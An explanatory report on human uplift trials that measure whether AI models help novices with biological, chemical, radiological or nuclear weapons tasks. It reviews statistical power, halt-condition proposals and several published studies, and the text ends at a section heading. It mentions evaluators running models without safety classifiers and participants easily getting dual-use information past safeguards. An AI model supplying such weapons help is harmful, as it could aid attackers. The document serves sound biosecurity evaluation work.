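# Human uplift trials as evidence for halting AI training: statistical power, ethical limits and credibility between states

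## What is a human uplift trial, and what would a training halt require of it?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much more people can do with an AI model than similar people can do with other public tools. This gain is called uplift. Researchers give one group the model and a comparable group only ordinary online sources, set both the same work and count who succeeds. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a little misleading, because some of these studies find no gain. Researchers have run such trials on programming, law and medicine, but the ones that bear on AI safety mostly concern dangerous skills, above all the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon.

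Attacks with biological weapons are very rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources. A model that supplied the expertise would remove part of that protection, though the article also describes the evidence for the most serious warnings as limited. Developers already use uplift trials when deciding how to release a model, but some proposals would stop the training of more capable models once a dangerous capability passes a set level. Justifying such a halt may require a much stronger trial than guiding a release does.

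### A simple trial

In a hypothetical trial of 200 volunteers with no laboratory experience, the organisers randomly assign 100 to an AI arm, which gets the model and the internet, and 100 to an internet arm, which gets only the internet. Each volunteer has two possible outcomes, one with the model and one without, but the organisers can observe only one of them. Because chance alone decides who gets the model, the arms will on average be alike in talent, patience and everything else, so the internet arm's success rate estimates what the AI arm's would have been without the model. The difference between the arms' mean outcomes estimates the average effect of the model, but does not show how the gains are distributed among individuals.

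Before the trial starts, the organisers name the primary endpoint, the one outcome on which the main conclusion will rest. They also prespecify the analysis, meaning they fix and record it before they know the results. Otherwise they could search the results afterwards for a striking one. If each of twenty independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

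*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological or chemical materials. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. These were proxy tasks, harmless tasks that stand in for steps of weapons work. The 77 people in the AI arm could use frontier models from three developers. The organisers blocked AI models on the laptops and network used by the 76 people in the internet arm. Assessors judged success without knowing which arm a participant was in. The primary endpoint was completion of the three tasks at the core of the workflow.

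A trial also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, user training and removal of refusals. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training with AI models before random assignment, and the models ran without the developers' safety classifiers. Most experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, thought participants need such training, or prior familiarity, if a study is meant to find a model's maximum effect. Many had also seen participants in AI arms use the model less than the researchers expected. Low uplift in such a trial may reflect participants' habits as much as the model's ability.

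### Why benchmarks and red-teaming cannot answer the same question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model works through by itself. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can rerun one on a new model in an afternoon. But Hong and colleagues point out that the existing biology benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks, and don't test hands-on skill or whether a novice can get useful help from the model.

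A more basic problem, which better questions would not fix, is that a benchmark has no control group of people with only internet access. A model might answer a virology question better than most virologists and still add nothing for a person who would have found the answer with a search engine, or who has the right answer and then ruins the sample. Frontier models were already outscoring experts on several biology benchmarks when Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms of their trial on the primary endpoint.

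In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model to see whether they can extract dangerous help. This involves a person using the model, but Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate. A virologist who obtains an alarming answer learns that the model can produce it, but not what a novice would have done with it or how far the same novice would have got without it. Her own knowledge also helped her ask the question and recognise a good reply.

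### Errors and intervals in one example

Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the AI arm of the 200-person trial succeed, and 10 of the 100 in the internet arm do. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the internet arm, here 20% divided by 10%, or 2. Suppose also that an agreement sets the threshold, the amount of uplift that triggers a halt, at a true risk ratio of 2.

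A true ratio well above or below 2 could easily have produced these counts, so they don't show that the model has reached the threshold. Classical statistics expresses this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The standard approximation here gives an interval from 0.99 to 4.05, so the counts are compatible with both no uplift and a fourfold gain.

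A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each size of effect was before the trial, and updates it with the data. Given that prior, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% credible interval. Two analysts can therefore get different intervals from the same 200 people and the same results. An analyst who starts with no view about either arm's success rate gets roughly 0.98 to 3.9, which is nearly the same as the classical interval. An analyst who was 95% sure beforehand that the ratio lay between a half and two gets a central estimate of 1.4 and an interval of about 0.86 to 2.3.

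A trial can mislead a decision-maker in two ways. A false alarm is the conclusion that uplift passes the threshold when it does not. A miss is the failure to conclude that it does when it does. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, so power and the chance of a miss add up to 100%. How often each error occurs depends on the true effect and on the rule for reading the result. Take the crudest rule, under which the parties halt whenever the AI arm's success rate is at least twice the internet arm's, and compare it with a stricter one that requires three times. If the internet arm's true success rate is 10%, the chances of a halt are these:

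| True risk ratio | Halt if observed ratio is at least 2 | Halt if observed ratio is at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 6% |
| 2.0 | 54% | 17% |
| 3.0 | 92% | 53% |

If the true ratio is 1.5, the model is below the threshold and any halt is a false alarm. The looser rule produces a false alarm 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the stricter rule. If the true ratio is 3, the looser rule has 92% power and so misses 8% of the time, while the stricter rule misses 47% of the time. A model exactly on the threshold has a roughly even chance of triggering a halt under the looser rule.

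A trial can show no significant difference even when there is real uplift. The usual significance test starts by assuming no effect, and a small trial may not have enough data to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a stated margin. In the example, the upper end of the confidence interval is 4.05, so the trial cannot rule out a tripling.

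### The halt condition, and who has proposed one

A halt condition is a finding that, under an agreement or policy, requires training of more capable models to stop. An uplift trial could provide that finding, but it tests an existing model, while the halt applies to models that nobody has trained yet. The parties must therefore also assume that a successor would help people at least as much. This assumption is probably safe in most cases, but the trial does not test it.

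The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing*. In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They all resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered versions based on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and law. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched around the opening of the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross.

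"Pacing" became the favoured word in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean control over when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains, so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

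Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to a halt condition. It proposes letting the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Uplift alone would not be enough under this wording, because a developer with good enough safeguards could continue. The sequel also calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

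Critics who want stronger limits on AI development doubt that capability findings are a workable trigger for them. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block training, but expects contested judgement calls given the state of risk assessment, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which a company must halt development until it has convinced outside auditors that its model is safe. He objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so approvals would rest on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, avoids this problem by proposing an end to production of chips that can train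 frontier models, which requires no finding about what any model can do.

### What is in force

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to tie a training halt to an uplift trial. Pacing still has no settled meaning or mechanism, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Among the laws that Paskov and colleagues list as bearing on evaluation, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models and California's SB 53 requires public reporting of safety evaluations. A duty to test or report falls short of a duty to stop training at a given result. US federal AI legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, although the change of control in Congress in January could revive it.

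The voluntary commitments contain even less on this point. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the steps that officials announced on 3 December: an external auditor, a board committee and internal controls. At a meeting convened from Paris on 9 November, developers committed to providing ways of interrupting their models, but according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

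The United States and China have a dialogue on "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) refers more broadly to "minimum guardrails" and does not describe a capability threshold.

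Companies sometimes delay training on their own. Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to a need for stronger safeguards and better alignment, and does not mention an uplift result.

### What a halt needs that a release decision does not

An agreement to halt training has to turn trial evidence into a yes-or-no decision at the threshold, and a risk ratio somewhere between 0.99 and 4.05 does not settle that decision. A developer deciding on a release can work with the same vague answer, because it can add filters, restrict the model to vetted users, or release it and monitor its use. It can even release the model with no answer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether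 its model Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

The trial also has to produce a result before developers train the next model. A company can hold back a finished model until its trial ends, but a halt has to stop the training of the successor, which may begin while the trial is still recruiting. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished work in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026.

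Under a halt agreement, false alarms and misses both have to be rare. A developer deciding on a release can lean towards caution, since a false alarm may lead to little more than some unnecessary filtering. A false alarm under a halt agreement stops useful work at every company the agreement covers, and a few of them might be enough to end the agreement. A miss lets a more dangerous model go into training after an apparently reassuring result. Moving the cut-off only exchanges one error for the other, as the table shows, so the parties need a better trial to make both rarer.

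Finally, parties who would gain from disputing the result have to accept it. For a release, the developer has to convince itself and perhaps a regulator. A halt binds companies and governments that lose by it, and it may please rivals who want them stopped, so both sides have reason to dispute the evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out key details of their methods for safety reasons, and a party that wants to keep training can say that the tasks were too easy or the internet arm too weak. It could also accept every count in the 200-person trial but insist on the sceptical prior, which lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4.

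## What have the trials run so far measured and found?

The results of published uplift trials seem to contradict one another. In one trial, novices with AI models solved biology problems about four times as accurately as novices without them. In another, people with models were no more likely to finish a sequence of laboratory tasks than people with only the internet. The trials tested different models on different people, but they differed most in what they counted as success. Success meant a written plan in some trials, correct answers at a computer in others, and finished laboratory work in a few.

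### Planning an attack on paper

Researchers began with exercises that needed no laboratory. In a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, non-scientists used chatbots to find dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses). The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have served the students just as well. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note the missing control group in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

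*The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared teams with and without access to an AI model. Fifteen teams played attackers planning a biological attack, each in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

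Twelve of these were "red cells", with a suggested mix of a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little experience with biology or language models. One "black cell" had a lot of practice with models but no background in biology or operations. The crimson and black cells all used a model, and no internet-only cell had members with similar backgrounds, so the quality of their plans could be due to their members as easily as to the model.

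Eight experts scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology therefore gets 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits attack plans because an attack fails if either the biology or the operations fail.

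The viability scores did not differ significantly between cells with and without a model. Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not assist with attack planning. Fifteen plans, only four of them from the internet arm, seem too few for such a firm conclusion. The RAND researchers thought that differences in the cells' skills and approaches probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted more teams in any future study.

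OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one biology course. OpenAI randomly gave some people in each half GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

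Both trials tested models from 2023, so a null result is very weak evidence about how much uplift a model from 2025 or 2026 would provide.

Anthropic measured a much larger effect in 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. It asked small groups to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders marked the plans. The internet arm averaged 25% and the Opus 4 arm averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as a gain of 2.53 times. This figure compares average marks, so it is not a risk ratio, and a plan with 63% of the marks might still fail because one step is missing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

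Amazon's study was far bigger. Gupta and colleagues report 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field, except in the nuclear part, which required no coursework. They wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario, using either a frontier model that had not yet been released or only public tools. Four to six experts then scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

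The study tested whether a model might help people write a plan from scratch or revise one they already had. One group planned from scratch with the model, and its scores could be compared with those of people who planned without it. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plans with it on the second. The first group provides the sounder test. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from another day's work.

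Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if a score rose significantly, and by enough to matter, in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four domains. In the chemical scenario, the model's improvements to the operational side of existing plans nearly met the threshold, but the experts saw no scientific gain. In at least one domain, scores moved significantly in opposite directions in the two comparisons, so measuring only one kind of help could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

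The chemical result also shows that a model can give good instructions without producing uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good advice adds little to a plan if the planner could have found equally good advice elsewhere or doesn't use it. Amazon later changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

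Amazon's finding on biology seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Amazon's size requirement was a tenth of the scale, which a gain of 38 points out of 100 would easily meet, so a stricter rule does not explain the difference. The companies tested different models, set different tasks and marked them differently. Any of these could be responsible, and neither study can separate their effects.

### Solving biology problems at a computer

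Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long coding and design problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with access to AI could consult several models and check one against another. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

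*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the accuracy rates behind this ratio as about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 is presumably an adjusted estimate. Even with models, novices got most of the problems wrong. The question format probably contributed to the low scores. On several tests, participants had to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten, so lucky guesses are rare and a nearly correct answer may get no credit.

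The estimate also rests on few people relative to the number of answers. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the six sets of short questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Because the same people worked both ways, differences in talent cannot explain the result. But if these ten were unusually good or bad at using models, that would affect six of the eight task sets. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one long task each, either with models or without. *Novice Uplift?* objects that the results were noisiest on the one task it regards as a real test of dual-use ability. On one of the long virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper at the start, which probably reduced the advantage that models could give.

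On four of the problem sets, experts had also answered the questions using the internet but no models. Novices with models outscored them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample. The difference in scores may be due as much to the time limit as to the models.

The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone may exist because those models were newer than the ones the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within their own study. Users can evidently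 fail to benefit from much of a model's ability, even when they only have to submit an answer. Refusals do not seem to have been the main obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

### Working in a laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. Only a wet-lab trial can show whether novices are able to carry out such protocols.

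Until 2026, wet-lab studies were small or short. Hong and colleagues include pilots by Anthropic and Los Alamos National Laboratory among these. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot, in which employees with no wet-lab experience had three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a marker protein. Some could use an AI reasoning model and the internet, and others could use only the internet. The researchers recorded which stages people completed and observed how they worked with the model, the equipment and each other. A pilot like this helps researchers find out what goes wrong in such a study, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of an effect.

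The only large trial is the one by Hong and colleagues, run by the non-profit Active Site. To meet its primary endpoint, participants had to complete three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

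Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why this endpoint was so unstable. A person has to succeed at three tasks to finish the core sequence, so the chances multiply. If each task had a 40% chance of success and the tasks were independent, only 6.4% of people would complete all three. If a model raised each chance to 48%, about 11% would. Among 77 people, that would mean eight or nine finishers instead of about five. One or two lucky participants can hide or imitate an effect of that size. In the actual trial, moving a single success from the internet arm to the AI arm would have reversed which arm did better.

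The individual tasks gave some signs of a benefit. The AI arm had the higher success rate in four of the five, and the clearest gap was in cell culture (growing and maintaining living cells), where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without. This gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This second result deserves less weight, partly because dropping people after random assignment can make the arms less alike and partly because cell culture was one of several outcomes the researchers examined. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

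Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that used data from every task to inform the estimate for each one and allowed for differences in participants' ability. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI models was 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true ratio exceeded 1 was 85.5%. The confidence interval for the primary endpoint has the same upper limit but describes a different quantity.

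This combined estimate is more informative than the count of nine finishers, but the researchers devised the analysis after the results were in. They conclude that the average effect per task was probably modest and that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely. That conclusion seems reasonable for novices using models from mid-2025. The interval still includes no effect, and the estimate for a typical task depends on treating these five tasks as representative of others.

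Results for partial progress more consistently favoured the AI arm. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each step except the final one in DNA assembly. A Bayesian analysis gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that people with models were likelier to reach a later stage. Models seem to have helped people get started, which in this trial meant working out an approach and identifying materials without any instructions. An attacker who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial cannot show how often this would happen because everyone stopped at the same time.

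Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm came to think that the models were helping them less, while people in the internet arm increasingly believed that a model would have helped. People in both arms named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The success rates were far lower than specialists had forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts for the core sequence as 12% in the internet arm and 27% in the AI arm. The ratio of these forecasts, 2.25, is also well above the pooled estimate of 1.42, though still inside its credible interval.

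### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Without and with models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 (2023 models) | 15 teams | Viability of a biological attack plan, 1 to 9 | Four teams without, eleven with | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 (GPT-4) | 100 experts and students | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Average rose by 0.88 for experts, 0.25 for students | Not significant |
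| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Small groups | Marks for a plan to acquire a biological weapon | 25% and 63% | 2.53 times the marks |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 (Amazon's pre-release model) | 527 people with limited training | Expert scores for plans in four weapons domains | Varied by domain and measure | Material uplift only in the radiological domain |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 (mainly 2025 models) | 57 biology novices | Accuracy on eight sets of computer tasks | About 5% and 17% | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
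| Hong and colleagues, 2026 (mid-2025 models) | 153 laboratory novices | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% and 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The same trial, pooled analysis | The same people | Success at a typical laboratory task | Estimated from all five tasks | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

The largest and smallest ratios in the table come from studies that used models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain the gap between the results on computer tasks and those in the laboratory. But better models may well explain why Anthropic's 2025 result was so much larger than the 2024 results.

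Ratios exaggerate some of the disagreement between results because they depend heavily on how many people succeed without help. Accuracy on the computer tasks rose from about 5% to 17%, and success in cell culture rose from 55.3% to 68.8%. The gains are nearly equal, at about 12 and 13.5 percentage points, but the first ratio is above 3 and the second is only about 1.25. Because 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded in cell culture, that ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with a model had succeeded.

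This does not remove the whole difference. The gain in cell culture is uncertain. Success rates for DNA assembly and virus production were low enough in both arms that a large ratio between the arms was possible, but models did not produce one.

The more basic reason is that a model can do more of the work when the product is an answer or a plan than when it is a laboratory result. In a written task, a participant could in principle submit the model's output unchanged, and the assessors would then see mostly the model's text. In a laboratory, the participant must understand the text, judge whether to trust it and act on it with living cells and small volumes of liquid, and can fail at any of these stages. Zhang and colleagues' participants already failed to use much of the models' ability when they asked questions and judged the answers.

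Hong and colleagues offer a related explanation for the weak connection between benchmark scores and their trial's results. Specialists write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, either at the start or after a reply, and may not notice when a reply is wrong. An expert using the same model would catch more of its errors.

Finally, reading "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" makes the results seem to conflict more than they do. So few people completed the core laboratory tasks that the trial had little statistical power to detect a difference in completion, and its interval does not rule out a doubling.

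### Did the novices fail for lack of hands-on skill?

One popular explanation of the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner may read in a protocol that cells must be kept healthy without learning what healthy cells look like. If this were the main barrier, better text from better models would help little, and the results from written and computer-based tests would greatly overstate the danger.

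If this explanation is correct, people in the AI arm should have succeeded at the parts that need only reading and reasoning, then failed at the lab work. DNA assembly is a good test of this because it starts with a purely computational step. Participants received a set of DNA fragments and the sequences they had to build, and had to work out which fragments to combine and by what method before starting the lab work.

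Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials for this task, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the correct DNA. At first, these records seemed to show that 44 people had a sound plan but could not carry it out.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It found that the coding was misleading, because many people had requested the right fragments along with others, and it mattered which ones they actually used.

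Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at each person's last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 had used the wrong fragments and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method. So 31 of the 48 people who failed had made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. The other 29 people reached the hands-on stage with fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at that stage was 41%, about double the 21% that the original coding implied.

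The 41% success rate is probably too high an estimate for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, and that those who chose wrongly might have failed there anyway. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed, and a lack of practical skill, or of time to acquire it, is still a plausible reason for many of those failures.

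The models contributed to the wrong choices. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People in the AI arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but were about as likely to request correct ones. The comparison of correct requests is weaker than it looks if the same generous coding applied to both arms. It remains unclear whether the models' advice at this step was worse than what people found for themselves, and the transcripts cannot settle this because the internet arm had no models to talk to.

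The cell culture result also fits poorly with the tacit-knowledge explanation. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which laboratories usually teach in person. Specialists had expected it to be hard for untrained people, but more than half of the internet arm succeeded. Models also seemed to help most with this task, while the step where their help fell badly short required no manual skill.

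Tacit knowledge still explains part of the result. The popularity of YouTube in both arms suggests that people needed to see techniques performed, and a text conversation is a poor substitute for that. But in DNA assembly, more of the recorded failures involved choosing the wrong fragments or method than choosing correctly and then failing at the bench. The trial therefore does not support the idea that hands-on skill is a barrier no improvement in models could overcome.

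### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who write many such prompts. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

By a rough calculation, better advice on a single computational step could have about doubled the AI arm's success on this task. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA correctly. The actual number was 12. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone would have followed the advice and that the people who originally chose wrongly were as good at the bench as those who chose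 well. It also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence.

The gain in advice was measured in models, and nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of what novices gain from a model released in 2026. Developers still test biological ability in other ways. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three evaluations from the safety documentation of OpenAI's November model. The first tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from academic laboratories. The second tests whether it can invent new computational methods in biology, and the third whether it can carry out a laboratory workflow in simulation, on harmless organisms. The model works alone in all three, so none of them measures how much it would improve a novice's chances.

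The simulated workflow points to a limit in the existing trials, which measure help that a person has to understand and carry out by hand. A model that can run more of the laboratory work through automated equipment would bypass some of the stages at which Active Site's participants failed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because better interfaces or links to laboratory automation could change the effect.

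Newer trials are scarce because they take a long time and skilled staff to run. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit 153 people before the lab work could begin. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operations, a bigger obstacle than money. It expects later trials to go faster now that one team has worked out how to do it.

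## How many participants would a trial need to detect dangerous uplift?

Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants. That was enough to rule out a tripling of novices' chances of completing the core tasks, but not to show whether models doubled or halved those chances. The trial would have needed about 640 people to detect a doubling reliably, and might have needed tens of thousands on a much harder task.

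The number of participants needed depends mostly on the base rate, the success rate of people who have only the internet. If the base rate is low, nearly everyone in both arms fails, and the comparison depends on the few who succeed.

### How to calculate the number

For a trial with two equal arms, the usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

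Here $p_1$ is the success rate the organisers expect in the internet arm, and $p_2$ is the success rate they want to be able to detect in the AI arm. The denominator is the square of the difference between them, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of participants.

The terms in square brackets measure noise. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, one person's result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variance is largest when half of people succeed and shrinks as success becomes very rare or nearly certain.

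The two $z$ values reflect how much error the organisers will tolerate. They measure distance in standard errors, the typical amount by which chance moves the observed difference from one trial to the next. $z_{\alpha}$ is the distance at which the organisers call a difference significant. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive in either direction 5% of the time if the model has no effect. $z_{\beta}$ is the extra distance needed to make a significant result likely, and it is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two values add up to 2.80, or 7.85 when squared.

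In the hypothetical 200-person trial, the success rates were 10% and 20%. Their variances, 0.09 and 0.16, sum to 0.25. Dividing that by the squared difference between the rates, 0.01, gives 25, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 196 people per arm. The trial had only 100 per arm, so its power to detect a true doubling was about 50%.

The table shows how many people each arm needs for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test:

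| Base rate | AI raises it by half | AI doubles it | AI triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 200 | 60 |
| 6.6% (Active Site's internet arm) | 1,090 | 320 | 100 |
| 1% | 7,700 | 2,300 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 78,400 | 23,500 | 7,800 |

When success is rare, detecting a doubling in the success rate takes about ten times as many participants if the base rate is a tenth as high. This is because the variance falls tenfold, while the squared difference between the arms falls a hundredfold. The trial needs roughly 60 to 70 successes across both arms, regardless of the number of failures, and Active Site's trial had nine.

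A low base rate matters much less if the model has a very large effect. If a model raised success from 1% to 20%, about 40 people per arm would probably be enough, although this approximation is rough for such a small trial. This is one reason why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model. A small trial could detect a model that makes many novices competent, but it would almost certainly miss one that raises their chances from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Whether that second model is dangerous depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm one success would do, neither of which the trial measures.

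### What went wrong with Active Site's estimate

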